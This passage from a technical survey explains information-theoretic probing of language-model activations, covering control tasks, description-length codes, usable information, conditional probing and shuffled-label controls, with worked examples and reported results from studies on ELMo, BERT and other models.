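$$\text{estimated gain} = \text{true gain} - \mathrm{KL}_{\text{BERT probe}} + \mathrm{KL}_{\text{fastText probe}}$$

The estimate is negative when the BERT probe's error exceeds the fastText probe's by more than the true gain. In Turkish, leaving aside sampling error, the BERT probe's error must have been at least 0.13 bits larger than the fastText probe's. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning from a limited training set.

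The Turkish result also shows that a researcher who followed the advice to use the best possible probe would get an excellent estimate of the mutual information but learn almost nothing about BERT. The probe on BERT's vectors gives a lower bound of 2.67 bits for the information in BERT, while the probe on fastText gives 2.80. Because the fastText vector is a function of BERT's vector, 2.80 is also a valid lower bound for BERT, and a better one. To get the best probe for BERT, the researcher would therefore build one that recovers the Turkish word from BERT's activations and then looks up its fastText vector. She could go further and have the probe recover the whole sentence, then run the best available tagger on the text.

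Positive estimates have the same weakness, because a difference between two lower bounds isn't a lower bound. Pimentel and colleagues tried a second control function that gives each word its own arbitrary vector, unrelated to its spelling. For English, the estimated gain was 0.41 bits over these vectors, compared with 0.16 over fastText vectors. If no two words share a fastText vector, both kinds of vector identify the word, so the true gain must be the same. The extra 0.25 bits reflect how much harder it is to learn tags from arbitrary vectors, which carry no information about the tag of a word that wasn't in the probe's training data.

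With perfect probes, the gain would equal the information that the rest of the sentence adds about a word's tag once the word is known. This is a property of the language, so it would be the same for any network that preserves its input. The gain couldn't exceed the uncertainty that remains about the tag when only the word is known. Estimated from tag counts in the annotated texts, this uncertainty is 0.26 bits for English and 0.08 for Turkish. Pimentel and colleagues warn that such estimates are too low, since a word that appears only once seems to have only one possible tag. They still conclude that most words are not very ambiguous, and that part-of-speech tagging is therefore a poor test of what a network encodes about context.

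A word's dependency label varies more with context. "Love" is the subject in "love is blind" but the object in "greed can blind love". The probe received the vectors of both the word and its head, so it only had to name the relation, not find the head. BERT did better than fastText in all eleven languages, by 12.2% in English and by less than 5% in five of the others. Pimentel and colleagues considered these improvements modest.

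The percentages understate BERT's advantage because they are shares of the label's total entropy, most of which fastText had already removed. In English, fastText left 1.00 of the original 4.48 bits of uncertainty, and BERT left 0.45, less than half as much. Accuracy rose from 78% with fastText to 91% with BERT, so errors also fell by more than half.

### Objections to control tasks

Pimentel and colleagues raised several objections to control tasks, the first being that they remove the ambiguity of language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label. The real task may require the probe to use context and the control task never does, so the two differ in more than whether their labels are meaningful. This difference can cause problems, such as the negative selectivity that Wang and colleagues later found for dependency length.

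Pimentel and colleagues next object that a control task can be solved without training a model. A lookup table reaches the highest possible control accuracy by returning the label each word had in the training data, and the most common label for any other word. They describe this table as having no learned parameters, but it stores an entry for every word, so it is not a simple predictor in the ordinary sense. Hewitt and Liang designed the task so that only memorisation would work, and the gap between a probe's accuracy and the table's measures how far the probe falls short of perfect memorisation.

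The more basic disagreement is whether memorisation is a fault. Pimentel and colleagues point out that people who learn a language also memorise a great deal, starting with its words, and that choosing probes for selectivity favours those that memorise badly. This is a fair objection if the goal is to measure how much information the activations contain. It matters less if the goal is to find out whether the network has grouped words by grammar, since a probe that memorises each word separately can succeed without that grouping.

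Pimentel and colleagues also disputed two of Hewitt and Liang's examples. In the first, an MLP tended to label singular names as plural when they ended in "s". Pimentel and colleagues replied that complex probes are more accurate overall, so a researcher who uses one is less likely to misjudge what the activations contain. In the second, a linear probe tagged words more accurately from ELMo's second layer than from a baseline built on its word vectors, but an MLP did not. They argued that this shows only that the second layer makes the information more accessible. Hewitt and Liang could accept that description, because many users of linear probes want to measure accessibility.

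### How the two kinds of control are related

Later in 2020, Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended Hewitt and Liang's distinction using Pimentel and colleagues' own equation. They rearranged it as

$$H_q(Y\mid X) = H(Y) - I(Y;X) + \mathrm{KL}$$

A low cross-entropy can come from activations that carry a lot of information or from a probe that has learned the task well and so has a small error. Zhu and Rudzicz conclude that the two explanations are different.

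This doesn't refute Pimentel and colleagues for a single set of activations, because the probe's error is never negative, so a low cross-entropy guarantees high mutual information. The error matters when a researcher compares two layers or networks. Suppose a label has 3.6 bits of entropy. One layer carries 3.5 bits about it, but the probe's error is 0.4, so the cross-entropy is 0.5. Another layer carries only 3.3 bits, but the probe's error is 0.1, so the cross-entropy is 0.4. The second layer gets the better score although it contains less information about the label.

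Zhu and Rudzicz also argue that control tasks and control functions are equivalent. They measured selectivity in bits, as the probe's cross-entropy on the control labels minus its cross-entropy on the real ones. Writing $C$ for the control label, the difference is

$$\big[H(C) - I(C;X) + \mathrm{KL}_C\big] - \big[H(Y) - I(Y;X) + \mathrm{KL}_Y\big]$$

They assume that the control labels are independent of the activations, so that $I(C;X)$ is zero. The difference is then the sum of the mutual information $I(Y;X)$, a constant, and the difference between two probe errors. The estimated gain has an error of the same form. If both controls are perfectly random, the two criteria differ only by terms that don't depend on the activations.

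Hewitt and Liang's control labels don't satisfy this assumption. Each word has a fixed label, so activations that identify the word also determine the label, and $I(C;X)$ is as large as it can be, equal to $H(C)$. The first bracket then reduces to $\mathrm{KL}_C$, and the whole expression becomes

$$\mathrm{KL}_C - \mathrm{KL}_Y - H(Y\mid X)$$

If the sentence leaves little doubt about the real tag, the last term is close to zero. Selectivity in bits is then the probe's error on the random labels minus its error on the real ones. It measures how much more easily the probe learned the real task, not how much information the activations contain. Pimentel and colleagues' fastText control doesn't meet the requirement of perfect randomness either, because a word's fastText vector reveals a great deal about its tag.

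Zhu and Rudzicz tested the link in practice by training probes on multilingual BERT to predict part-of-speech tags in English, French and Spanish, using more than 10,000 combinations of settings. They ranked the settings by selectivity and by gain. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish. Zhu and Rudzicz describe this as high agreement because they found similar correlations, from 0.06 to 0.18, when they measured a single criterion by accuracy and by cross-entropy and compared the results.

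Correlations this low are normally weak evidence of agreement. The comparison suggests that switching from accuracy to cross-entropy can reorder the probes about as much as switching from one control to the other. The broader patterns were more consistent, since by both criteria smaller probes were generally better and a small amount of weight decay helped. Zhu and Rudzicz recommend choosing probes with some kind of control instead of relying on cross-entropy alone.

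### Ease of extraction and the return of the dispute

Pimentel and colleagues concede that Hewitt and Liang's work can also be understood in terms of ease of extraction. BERT may make grammatical information easier to extract than it is from a sequence of words, even though the amount of information is the same. They call for future research to define ease of extraction rigorously but don't attempt it themselves. They argue that counting a probe's layers would not be enough, because an MLP with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function if the layer is wide enough. Other researchers proposed two measures of ease of extraction at about the same time, description length and usable information.

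Two of the group's members, Pimentel and Cotterell, later revised the analysis in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021). They write that the 2020 paper had considered only the limit of unlimited data, in which there would be no point in using a pre-trained network. Their alternative measure depends on how many labelled examples an idealised learner has seen. The data processing inequality doesn't apply to this measure, so a network can make information more available by processing a sentence. The measure can also be negative. With very few examples, BERT's long vectors led the learner to overfit, and it predicted labels less well than it would have without the vectors.

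The dispute over probe size has since reappeared in research that intervenes on networks instead of only reading their activations. In a method called causal abstraction, a researcher proposes a simple algorithm that the network might be following, then swaps part of the activations between two inputs and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. To find the right part, she trains an alignment map, a reversible function that re-encodes the activations. Most researchers have used linear maps. Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map can be any reversible function, every algorithm can be matched perfectly to every network that meets a few conditions, including that its activations preserve the input.

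They tested this on Pythia models with indirect-object identification, which He and colleagues also used. A sufficiently flexible map made the proposed algorithm fit perfectly even when the network's weights were random. In the model with 410 million weights, a map with eight layers fitted almost perfectly throughout training, although the model only began to solve the task at around step 3,000. Linear maps came close to a perfect fit only once the model was fully trained. Using only linear maps avoids the problem but assumes that the network encodes information linearly. Sutter and colleagues write that probing researchers never settled how to balance a probe's complexity against its accuracy, and that they know of no principled way to do so for alignment maps.

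## Measuring how easily a label can be read: description length and usable information

Pimentel and colleagues did not define how easily a probe can extract a label, but two papers from 2020 did. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov counted the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations, including any bits needed to describe the probe. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues measured how much a stated family of predictors can reduce the uncertainty about a label. Either measure can differ between two layers that contain the same Shannon information about the label.

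### Sending the labels in blocks

Voita and Titov describe a game. Alice has $n$ activation vectors $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and their labels $y_1,\dots,y_n$. Bob has only the activation vectors, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If they already share a probe that gives each label a probability $p(y\mid x)$, she needs

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 p(y_i\mid x_i)$$

bits, to within a single bit. This is the probe's cross-entropy, added up over the dataset instead of averaged. A label costs 0.15 bits if the probe gave it a probability of 0.9, and 6.6 bits if the probe gave it 0.01.

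But Bob doesn't have the probe, because Alice trained it on labels he hasn't seen. She has to send the probe too, and the description length is the total number of bits for the probe and the labels. If Alice ignored the activations and used the same number of bits for each of the $K$ possible labels, she would need $n\log_2 K$ bits to send all $n$ labels. The compression is the length of this uniform code divided by the description length.

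The online code (also called the prequential code) conveys the probe without sending any weights. Alice and Bob agree in advance on the probe's design, its random starting weights and the training procedure. Alice sends a small first block of labels with the uniform code. Both of them train the probe on that block, and since they started from the same weights, they now have identical probes. Alice uses hers to encode the next block, Bob uses his to decode it, and both retrain on everything sent so far. They continue until Bob has all the labels. If the blocks end at positions $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S = n$, and $\theta_i$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ examples, the total is

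$$L^{\text{online}} = t_1\log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\;\sum_{j=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}(y_j\mid x_j)$$

Suppose Alice has 16 yes/no labels and could send them using either of two sets of activations. The table shows the probability that the probe assigns to the correct label at each stage and the number of bits needed to send that block.

| Labels sent | First set: probability | First set: bits | Second set: probability | Second set: bits |
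|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | uniform code | 2.0 | uniform code | 2.0 |
| 3–4 | 0.70 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| 5–8 | 0.90 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 2.9 |
| 9–16 | 0.97 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 2.6 |
| Total | | 4.0 | | 9.5 |

Now suppose that a probe trained on all 16 examples gives each correct label a probability of 0.98 with either set. The two final probes are equally good, but the first set compresses the labels by a factor of 4 and the second by a factor of only 1.7, because the probe needed more examples to reach that probability with the second set.

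Voita and Titov estimate how many bits of the online code are due to the probe by subtracting the final probe's cross-entropy on all the data from the code's length. The final probe in the example would need about 0.5 bits for the 16 labels, so the probe accounts for 3.5 bits in the first set and 9 in the second. Léonard Blier and Yann Ollivier had argued from intuition in 2018 that the online code must somehow contain a description of the trained network. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proves a version of this claim. It shows that the difference between the online code's length and the final cross-entropy is an upper bound on a description length for the network's parameters, provided that this length is measured against the distribution of parameters that the training algorithm tends to produce.

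### Charging for the probe's weights

Alice could also send Bob the trained weights and then the labels. Voita and Titov used a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units on ELMo's 1,024 activations. It has about 2 million weights, and sending them naively, at 32 bits each, would take more than twelve times as many bits as sending all the labels with the uniform code.

The variational code brings this cost down by sending each weight only as precisely as the task requires. Alice and Bob agree on a prior $\alpha$, a distribution of plausible weights before training. Instead of a single value for each weight, training produces a distribution $\beta$, which is narrow if the exact value matters and wide if it doesn't. The description length is

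$$L^{\text{var}} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\beta\,\|\,\alpha) + \mathbb{E}_{\beta}\big[L(w)\big]$$

where $L(w)$ is the number of bits that all the labels take with a probe whose weights are $w$, averaged over weights drawn from $\beta$. The first term is the cost of the weights and the second is the cost of the labels. Training minimises the sum, so the probe acquires a precise weight only if that saves more bits on the labels than it costs.

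For a single weight, suppose the prior is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the task requires a weight of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the weight takes 2.8 bits to describe. If a standard deviation of 0.5 is good enough, it takes 0.6 bits, and a weight whose distribution stays at the prior takes none. Voita and Titov used a different prior, one that encourages removing whole units, so they could also see how large a probe each task needed.

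### The ELMo tags in kilobits

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment with the same text, the same kind of control task and the two-layer MLP probe described above. In each pair of numbers, the first is for the real tags and the second for the control tags.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy (%) | Variational code (kbits) | Online code (kbits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
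| First recurrent layer | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| Second recurrent layer | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

On the first recurrent layer, accuracies on the real and control tags differ by less than 6 points, but the control tags take more than five times as many bits with either code. With 45 possible tags, the uniform code uses $\log_2 45 \approx 5.49$ bits for each of the 950,028 labels, or about 5,095 kbits in total at 1,024 bits per kbit. Compared with the uniform code, the variational code compresses the real tags about 60 times, to less than a tenth of a bit per label, and the control tags about 11 times.

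On the word vectors, accuracy points the wrong way. The probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, yet the random tags still took more bits. (Voita and Titov write that the control codes are at least twice as long as the real ones. That is true of the recurrent layers, but on the word vectors the ratio is about 1.6 for the variational code and 1.7 for the online code.)

The variational probes also differed greatly in size. On the first recurrent layer, the probe for the real tags kept 55 of 1,000 units in its first hidden layer and 35 of 1,000 in its second, while the probe for the control tags kept 272 and 260. Hewitt and Liang had searched by hand for small probes that still performed well, but here the training procedure produced them.

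Some of the gap between the codes would exist no matter which network produced the activations. The control tags are random, so Bob can't learn the tag of a new word type until Alice conveys it. If the text has $V$ word types and each random tag has an entropy of $H(C)$ bits, no code can average fewer than $V \times H(C)$ bits. For example, 10,000 types at 4 bits each would take at least 40,000 bits. A long control code by itself is therefore no evidence about ELMo. The informative number is the length of the code for the real tags, compared across layers or networks.

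### How stable the description length is

Voita and Titov repeated the experiment with ten probes that had one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. On the first recurrent layer, the variational code for the real tags stayed between 82 and 85 kbits and the online code between 87 and 96. The codes for the control tags varied much more, from 468 to 648 kbits (variational) and from 477 to 790 kbits (online), and were longest for the smallest probes. The control code was still longer than the real one for every probe and on every layer, whereas accuracy on the word vectors was higher for the control tags with eight of the ten probes.

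Part of this stability comes from the variational method itself, because a probe that starts with 1,000 units and one that starts with 100 can both end up with 50. All ten probes were MLPs, so the experiment doesn't show whether a linear probe would have given a similar description length.

Accuracy also depended on the probe's random starting weights. With one set of weights, the probe scored 97.48% on the first recurrent layer and 97.31% on the second. With another set, it scored 97.38% on the first and 97.48% on the second. The description lengths ranked the first layer ahead each time.

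Voita and Titov also compared ELMo with a copy that kept the trained word vectors but had random weights in its recurrent layers. On part-of-speech tags from a larger collection of text, a probe on the first layer was 97.8% accurate for the trained network and 95.7% for the random one. The online code was 192 kbits for the trained network and 294 kbits, about 50% longer, for the random one. With the word vectors alone, it was 462 kbits. Randomly mixing in the neighbouring words, without training the recurrent layers, therefore achieved more than 60% of the reduction from 462 to 192 kbits.

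The two codes sometimes disagreed in these experiments. In coreference, the probe decides whether two phrases refer to the same thing. The online code for this task on the second layer was shorter for the trained network than for the random one, at 55 kbits against 65, but the variational code was slightly longer for the trained network, at 56.8 kbits against 54.3. Blier and Ollivier had found a larger disagreement on image datasets, where the variational code compressed much less than the online code. Voita and Titov called it surprising that the two codes generally agreed in their own experiments, and suggested that the earlier result might be due to the particular variational method.

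Researchers still use these codes. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) uses the online code to measure how strongly a model's activations reflect features of speech sounds, and reports compression to compare languages with datasets of different sizes. *PolyPythias* (2025), a study of fifty language model training runs, trains its probes to minimise description length and finds that the models' activations are similar across runs with different random seeds.

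*Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) combines the online code with random labels to study Chronos, a time-series forecasting model. It assumes that a selective probe will not compress the random labels, so the online code will need at least as many bits for them as the uniform code. This assumption is reasonable if the labels contain no recurring pattern. It would be wrong for Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, where each word always has the same random tag and an MLP can compress the labels by a factor of 11.

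### What a stated family of predictors can use

Xu and colleagues started from the fact that Shannon's theory ignores limits on computation, a weakness cryptographers had long worked around. Suppose someone intercepts an encrypted message and knows its public key. With unlimited computation, they could recover the original text, so the encrypted message has the same mutual information as the original with anything one might want to predict, such as its topic. But no one with realistic computing power could predict the topic from the encrypted version.

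To take this into account, the researcher specifies a predictive family $\mathcal{V}$, the set of functions that the observer may use to turn $x$ into probabilities for $y$. In probing, this could be every linear probe on $d$ activations. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average cross-entropy that any member of the family can reach or approach:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid X) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[x](y)\big]$$

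The usable information, or $\mathcal{V}$-information, is the amount by which access to $X$ lowers it:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X\to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid\varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid X)$$

where $\varnothing$ means that the observer gets no input. Xu and colleagues require that every observer be able to ignore the input, for instance by setting its weights to zero. This guarantees that $\mathcal{V}$-information is never negative. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, it equals mutual information. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains only linear predictions with normally distributed errors of fixed size, it equals $R^2$ multiplied by the variance of the target.

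Suppose again that a label is "yes" when two activations have the same sign, and that the activations, $a$ and $b$, are each independently $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. Together they determine the label, so their mutual information with it is 1 bit. But no linear probe can do better than give "yes" a probability of one half every time, so the usable information for linear probes is zero. If the next layer multiplies the two activations, a linear probe can read the label from the product, so the usable information rises to 1 bit while the mutual information stays at 1 bit.

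Computation can therefore create usable information, although it can't create Shannon information, so the data processing inequality doesn't hold for usable information. Decrypting a message creates usable information, and on this account a neural network does too when it turns raw text into activations from which a small probe can read the grammar. $\mathcal{V}$-information is also asymmetric, unlike mutual information. For example, multiplying two large primes is easy but factoring the result is thought to be hard, so an observer with limited computing power can predict the product from the primes but not the reverse.

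$\mathcal{V}$-information is easier to estimate than mutual information, which is very hard to measure for long vectors. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the error of an estimate from $N$ examples. The bound depends on the family's Rademacher complexity, which measures how well its members can fit random noise on $N$ examples and is similar to probe capacity. For many families, the error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$. A larger family can use more information, but more data is needed to estimate how much.

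$\mathcal{V}$-information is defined using the best predictor in the family, no matter how many labelled examples it takes to find that predictor. If the family includes MLPs large enough to memorise a random tag for every word type, then by this definition the activations contain a great deal of usable information about the random tags, even though memorising them would increase the description length.

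### What a layer adds to the word vectors

Neither measure, as described so far, shows whether ELMo's first recurrent layer represents parts of speech better than its second. The real tags take fewer bits to encode using the first layer, but so do the control tags, because the probe can recognise words more easily there. Hewitt and Liang had suspected that easier word recognition alone might explain the first layer's advantage.

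In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) tested this by giving the probe the word's identity along with the activations. The usual comparison, which they call baselined probing, trains one probe on the activations and another on a baseline $B$, such as the word vectors, and subtracts the second score from the first. This can understate what the activations add. For example, a layer might show whether an ambiguous word such as "run" is a noun or a verb, but contain no information about the many words that have only one possible tag. A probe on this layer would score lower than one on the word vectors, even though the layer contains exactly the information the word vectors lack.

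Conditional probing gives the baseline to both probes. The input to one is the baseline joined to the activations, and the input to the other is the baseline joined to a string of zeros. The difference in their cross-entropies estimates

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X\to Y\mid B) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid B) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid B, X)$$

A layer then loses nothing for leaving out what the word vectors already provide, and gains nothing for repeating it.

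Hewitt and colleagues used linear probes, with ELMo's word vectors as the baseline. The table gives their results in bits for the two recurrent layers.

| Property | Baselined, first layer | Baselined, second layer | Conditional, first layer | Conditional, second layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 17 tags | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Part of speech, finer tags | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
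| Dependency label | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entity | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

For the finer tags, the first layer's lead shrinks from 0.04 bits to 0.01, and for the 17 broad tags it halves. Most of the layer's advantage on parts of speech came from information already in the word vectors, as Hewitt and Liang had suspected. The remaining lead is so small that rounding to two decimals could account for much of it. On dependency labels, the first layer still leads by 0.13 bits, down from 0.18, so it evidently provides more information about context there.

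For sentiment on the first layer, the conditional figure is 0.17 bits, slightly lower than the baselined figure of 0.18. It should never be lower, because a probe that gets the baseline as well as the activations has all the information that a probe on the activations alone has. The difference must come from estimation error, which suggests that other differences of 0.01 bits in the table shouldn't be given much weight either.

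Hewitt and colleagues found a larger effect in RoBERTa, a 2019 variant of BERT with twelve layers above its word vectors. With baselined probing, information about parts of speech appeared to fade in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that the information that fades is mostly already available from the word vectors, while the information added from context remains usable much deeper into the network. Conditioning on the word vectors did not change the trend for named entities or sentiment.

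The method removes only what a probe from the chosen family can read from the baseline. If a later layer arranged the words so that a linear probe could memorise their tags more easily than it could from the word vectors, the layer's score would still include that advantage.

The size of a conditional gain also depends on the data. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained small transformers to combine the results of several scientific studies. Each study reports an estimate and its sampling variance. The true effects also vary between studies by an amount the model isn't given, and the best weighting depends on that amount. Garg then used a linear probe to predict the logarithm of the studies' total weight from the model's activations. When Garg switched to data in which sampling noise mattered more, the probe's conditional gain in $R^2$ over the known sampling variances fell from 0.58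 to 0.31. This drop makes the activations look less informative.

But there was also less information to find. Garg defines the headroom as the difference between a floor, the score that the restricted baseline allows, and a ceiling, the best score possible from everything the model receives. The headroom, also estimated with linear probes, fell from 0.62 to 0.33, so the gain stayed at 0.95 of the headroom. Because the data are artificial, Garg could also calculate the true ceiling, which fell too, from 0.82 to 0.47. In most probing studies, researchers can only estimate the ceiling, and an estimate that is too low makes the gain's share of the headroom look too high.

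### A learner with a limited number of examples

Pimentel and Cotterell object to measuring ease of extraction by the size or complexity of the probe, since researchers don't agree on how to define complexity. They would rather fix how much the learner knows about the task and ask how much it can get out of the activations. Their Bayesian mutual information is

$$I_\theta(X\to Y\mid d_N) = H_\theta(Y\mid d_N) - H_\theta(Y\mid X, d_N)$$

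where $d_N$ is a set of $N$ labelled examples. Each term on the right is a cross-entropy, the average of $-\log_2$ of the probability that a learner gives to the correct label after seeing those examples, without the activations in the first term and with them in the second.

This quantity can be negative because the learner's beliefs can be wrong. Suppose $X$ and $Y$ are unrelated coin tosses, but the learner starts out believing that they match two times out of three. Without seeing $X$, it gives each outcome of $Y$ a probability of one half, and its average log loss is 1 bit. After seeing $X$, it gives the matching outcome a probability of two thirds, but the tosses match only half the time, so its average log loss rises to 1.085 bits. The information is therefore $1 - 1.085 = -0.085$ bits. More examples would correct the belief and bring the figure back towards zero.

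Pimentel and Cotterell prove that, under certain conditions, Bayesian mutual information approaches Shannon's mutual information as $N$ grows if the learner can represent the true probabilities. Otherwise, it approaches the $\mathcal{V}$-information for the family of predictors that the learner can represent. Bayesian mutual information is also closely related to the online code. With blocks of one label each, the length of the online code is the total number of bits the learner needs to encode each label in turn, while Bayesian mutual information describes a single stage of learning. This total grows without limit as the dataset does. Pimentel and Cotterell consider this a drawback of description length, and it is why two description lengths are comparable only for the same set of labels.

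Pimentel and Cotterell trained probes on 50 dataset sizes, from one example to a whole annotated collection, in English, Basque, Marathi and Turkish. In English, ALBERT, a more compact relative of BERT, made the most information about parts of speech available. In the other three languages, multilingual BERT provided about as much as fastText's fixed word vectors. Random word vectors were much harder to learn from, but in English they slowly caught up with fastText as the number of examples increased, as the theory predicts for two kinds of vector that both identify the word. The probes were only approximately Bayesian. An ideal Bayesian learner averages over all plausible weights, but this was impractical, so they used the single most probable set.

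### An observer with limited time

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, limit how long the observer may compute. They consider all programs that can assign a probability to a piece of data $X$ within $T$ steps, and choose the program $P^*$ that minimises

$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 1/P(X)\big]$$

where $|P|$ is the program's length in bits. They call the length of $P^*$ the epiplexity of the data, meaning the structure that this observer can learn. The second term, evaluated for $P^*$, is the time-bounded entropy, meaning what still looks random to the observer.

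A pseudorandom number generator shows how far this can be from Shannon's measure. It stretches a random seed of, say, 256 bits into a string of a million bits. The string's Shannon entropy is at most 256 bits, because the seed determines the whole string. But if the generator is secure, nobody without the seed can predict the next bit in a reasonable time with noticeably better accuracy than guessing. Finzi and colleagues prove that for an observer with limited time and no seed, the string's time-bounded entropy is close to its full length and its epiplexity is close to zero.

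Finzi and colleagues define a version for predicting a label from an input, which has the same two parts as the variational code: the length of the predictor and the code length of the labels given the predictor. One of their methods for estimating epiplexity is to train a network and take the area under its loss curve above the final loss, which is essentially how Voita and Titov estimated the code length of a probe from the online code. Finzi and colleagues call this estimate heuristic and also developed a more rigorous one, in which a student network learns from data generated by a teacher. The heuristic estimates are typically larger, but the two correlate well across datasets.

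Finzi and colleagues want to choose training data for new models, so they treat a long predictor as a sign that a model can learn a lot from the data. In probing, a long predictor suggests that the probe had to do much of the computation itself.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses $\mathcal{V}$-information to describe what training does to a language model. A well-posed arithmetic problem determines its answer, so in Shannon's sense the answer adds no information once the question is known. But training can make the answer easier to compute from the model's activations, which increases the information that a fixed family of predictors can use.

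Another proposal is to measure how the model responds to more training, instead of training a probe. A checkpoint's "reachability" is defined as the highest expected score that a permitted set of training methods can achieve from it within a fixed budget. Two checkpoints of the language model OLMo both solved 3.5% of a set of synthetic arithmetic problems. After the same reinforcement learning, the best run from one reached 8.5%, while the best run from the other reached 55%.

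Rewarding correct answers gives the model information about the task, much as labels do for a probe, so Mao and colleagues also ran experiments with random rewards. In one, they trained two checkpoints on identical answers with identical random rewards. Over 16 runs, the later checkpoint gained 4.5 points on average and the earlier one 0.6. The later checkpoint's best run went from 13.5% to 80%, but identifying it requires grading the runs, which brings back the information about correct answers that the random rewards were meant to exclude. The averages are better evidence, and they match the definition of reachability, which uses expected scores.

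### Why every measure needs an observer

To get a number from any of these measures, a researcher has to make choices that the network doesn't settle.

| Measure | What the researcher chooses | What happens as labelled data increase |
|---|---|---|
| Online code | Probe design, training procedure, block sizes | Total number of bits grows |
| Variational code | Probe design, prior over the weights | Total number of bits grows |
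| $\mathcal{V}$-information | Family of predictors | Estimate settles on one value for that family |
| Bayesian mutual information | Learner, prior beliefs, number of examples | Approaches $\mathcal{V}$-information or mutual information |
| Epiplexity | Time limit | Usually grows |

The choices can be easy to overlook with the online code because it has no term for the size of the probe. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out that the code's length depends instead on the learning algorithm. A better optimiser would shorten the code without any change to the activations. Hewitt and colleagues add that measuring description length still requires choosing a family of probes to search, as $\mathcal{V}$-information does. They regard the two measures as complementary, since only description length reflects how many examples the probe needs.

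Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the labels, barely depends on the observer's choices. Switching to another programming language changes it by at most a fixed number of bits, however long the data. But it can't be computed in general, and it places no limit on how long the program may run. Finzi and colleagues note that pseudorandom strings therefore count as simple, because a short program can produce them.

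The two activations $a$ and $b$ from the earlier example show why no ranking of layers can hold for every observer. Suppose one layer contains $a$ and $b$, and the next contains $ab$ and $b$. Either layer can be computed from the other, since $ab \times b = a$, so both have 1 bit of mutual information with the label "$a$ and $b$ match". A linear probe can use none of that information on the first layer and all of it on the second. A different observer might only be able to multiply a layer's two activations. On the first layer the product is $ab$, which gives the label exactly. On the second it is $a$, which reveals nothing about whether $a$ and $b$ match. The two observers therefore correctly rank the layers in opposite orders.

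One reason to prefer the linear observer is that the next layer could probably read the same information, which is also a reason neuroscientists give for using linear decoders. Hewitt and colleagues treat the choice of family as a hypothesis about how the network encodes a property and deliberately avoid saying which family is correct.

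## Reasoning models: which labels to randomise

Whichever family of probes a researcher chooses, she still needs to know how much those probes can learn by themselves. Many recent studies try to find out by retraining the probe on "random labels", but the phrase covers two different controls, and only the second, the control task, measures how much a probe can memorise. In a shuffled-label control, the researcher permutes the labels across individual examples. In a control task, she draws one random label for each recurring unit, as Hewitt and Liang did for word types, and the unit keeps that label throughout.

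The difference has become important in research on chains of thought, the intermediate steps that many language models write out before they answer. Reasoning models are trained to do this at length. Studies from 2026 use both controls, sometimes with the wrong interpretation.

### Why every probe fails on shuffled labels

Suppose a researcher shuffles the labels of all her examples, trains a probe on most of them and tests it on the rest. If the examples are independent, the test labels have no connection with the test activations or with anything in the training data. Let $p(y)$ be the share of test examples that have the label $y$, and $q(y)$ the share of the probe's answers that are $y$. The expected accuracy is

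$$\sum_y p(y)\,q(y)$$

With $K$ equally common labels, the probe's expected accuracy is $1/K$ whatever it answers. With unequal labels, it can't exceed the share of the most common label. Neither value depends on the probe's size, so a probe with a hundred weights and one with a hundred billion would both score at chance.

*Knowing Before Answering* (Huq, Child and colleagues, 2026) reports this result for 13 language models with 90 million to 32 billion weights. Linear probes had to predict whether a set of documents was sufficient to answer a question, insufficient or contradictory. Across the models, accuracy on held-out questions ranged from 0.69 to 0.91 with the real labels and from 0.326 to 0.341 with shuffled labels. Guessing would give 0.333. Huq and colleagues conclude that the probes depend on meaningful labels and don't simply separate arbitrary classes. The real labels must follow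 some pattern that carries over to new questions. But the probes may well have separated the arbitrary classes in their training data, and accuracy on held-out questions can't show whether they did.

Even a linear probe can fit a surprising number of arbitrary labels. If "yes" is $+1$ and "no" is $-1$, it is enough to find weights $w$ and a bias $b$ such that

$$w^{\top}h_i + b = y_i$$

for every training example $i$. This gives one equation per example and $d+1$ unknowns, which is why a linear probe can fit any labelling of $d+1$ examples unless they line up in some special way. Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 activations per token at each layer, so a linear probe can fit any two-class labelling of up to 4,097 tokens. By a theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965, it can also fit half of all possible labellings of twice as many. Yet a probe that has just fitted 4,097 random labels perfectly will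 get only about half of any new ones right.

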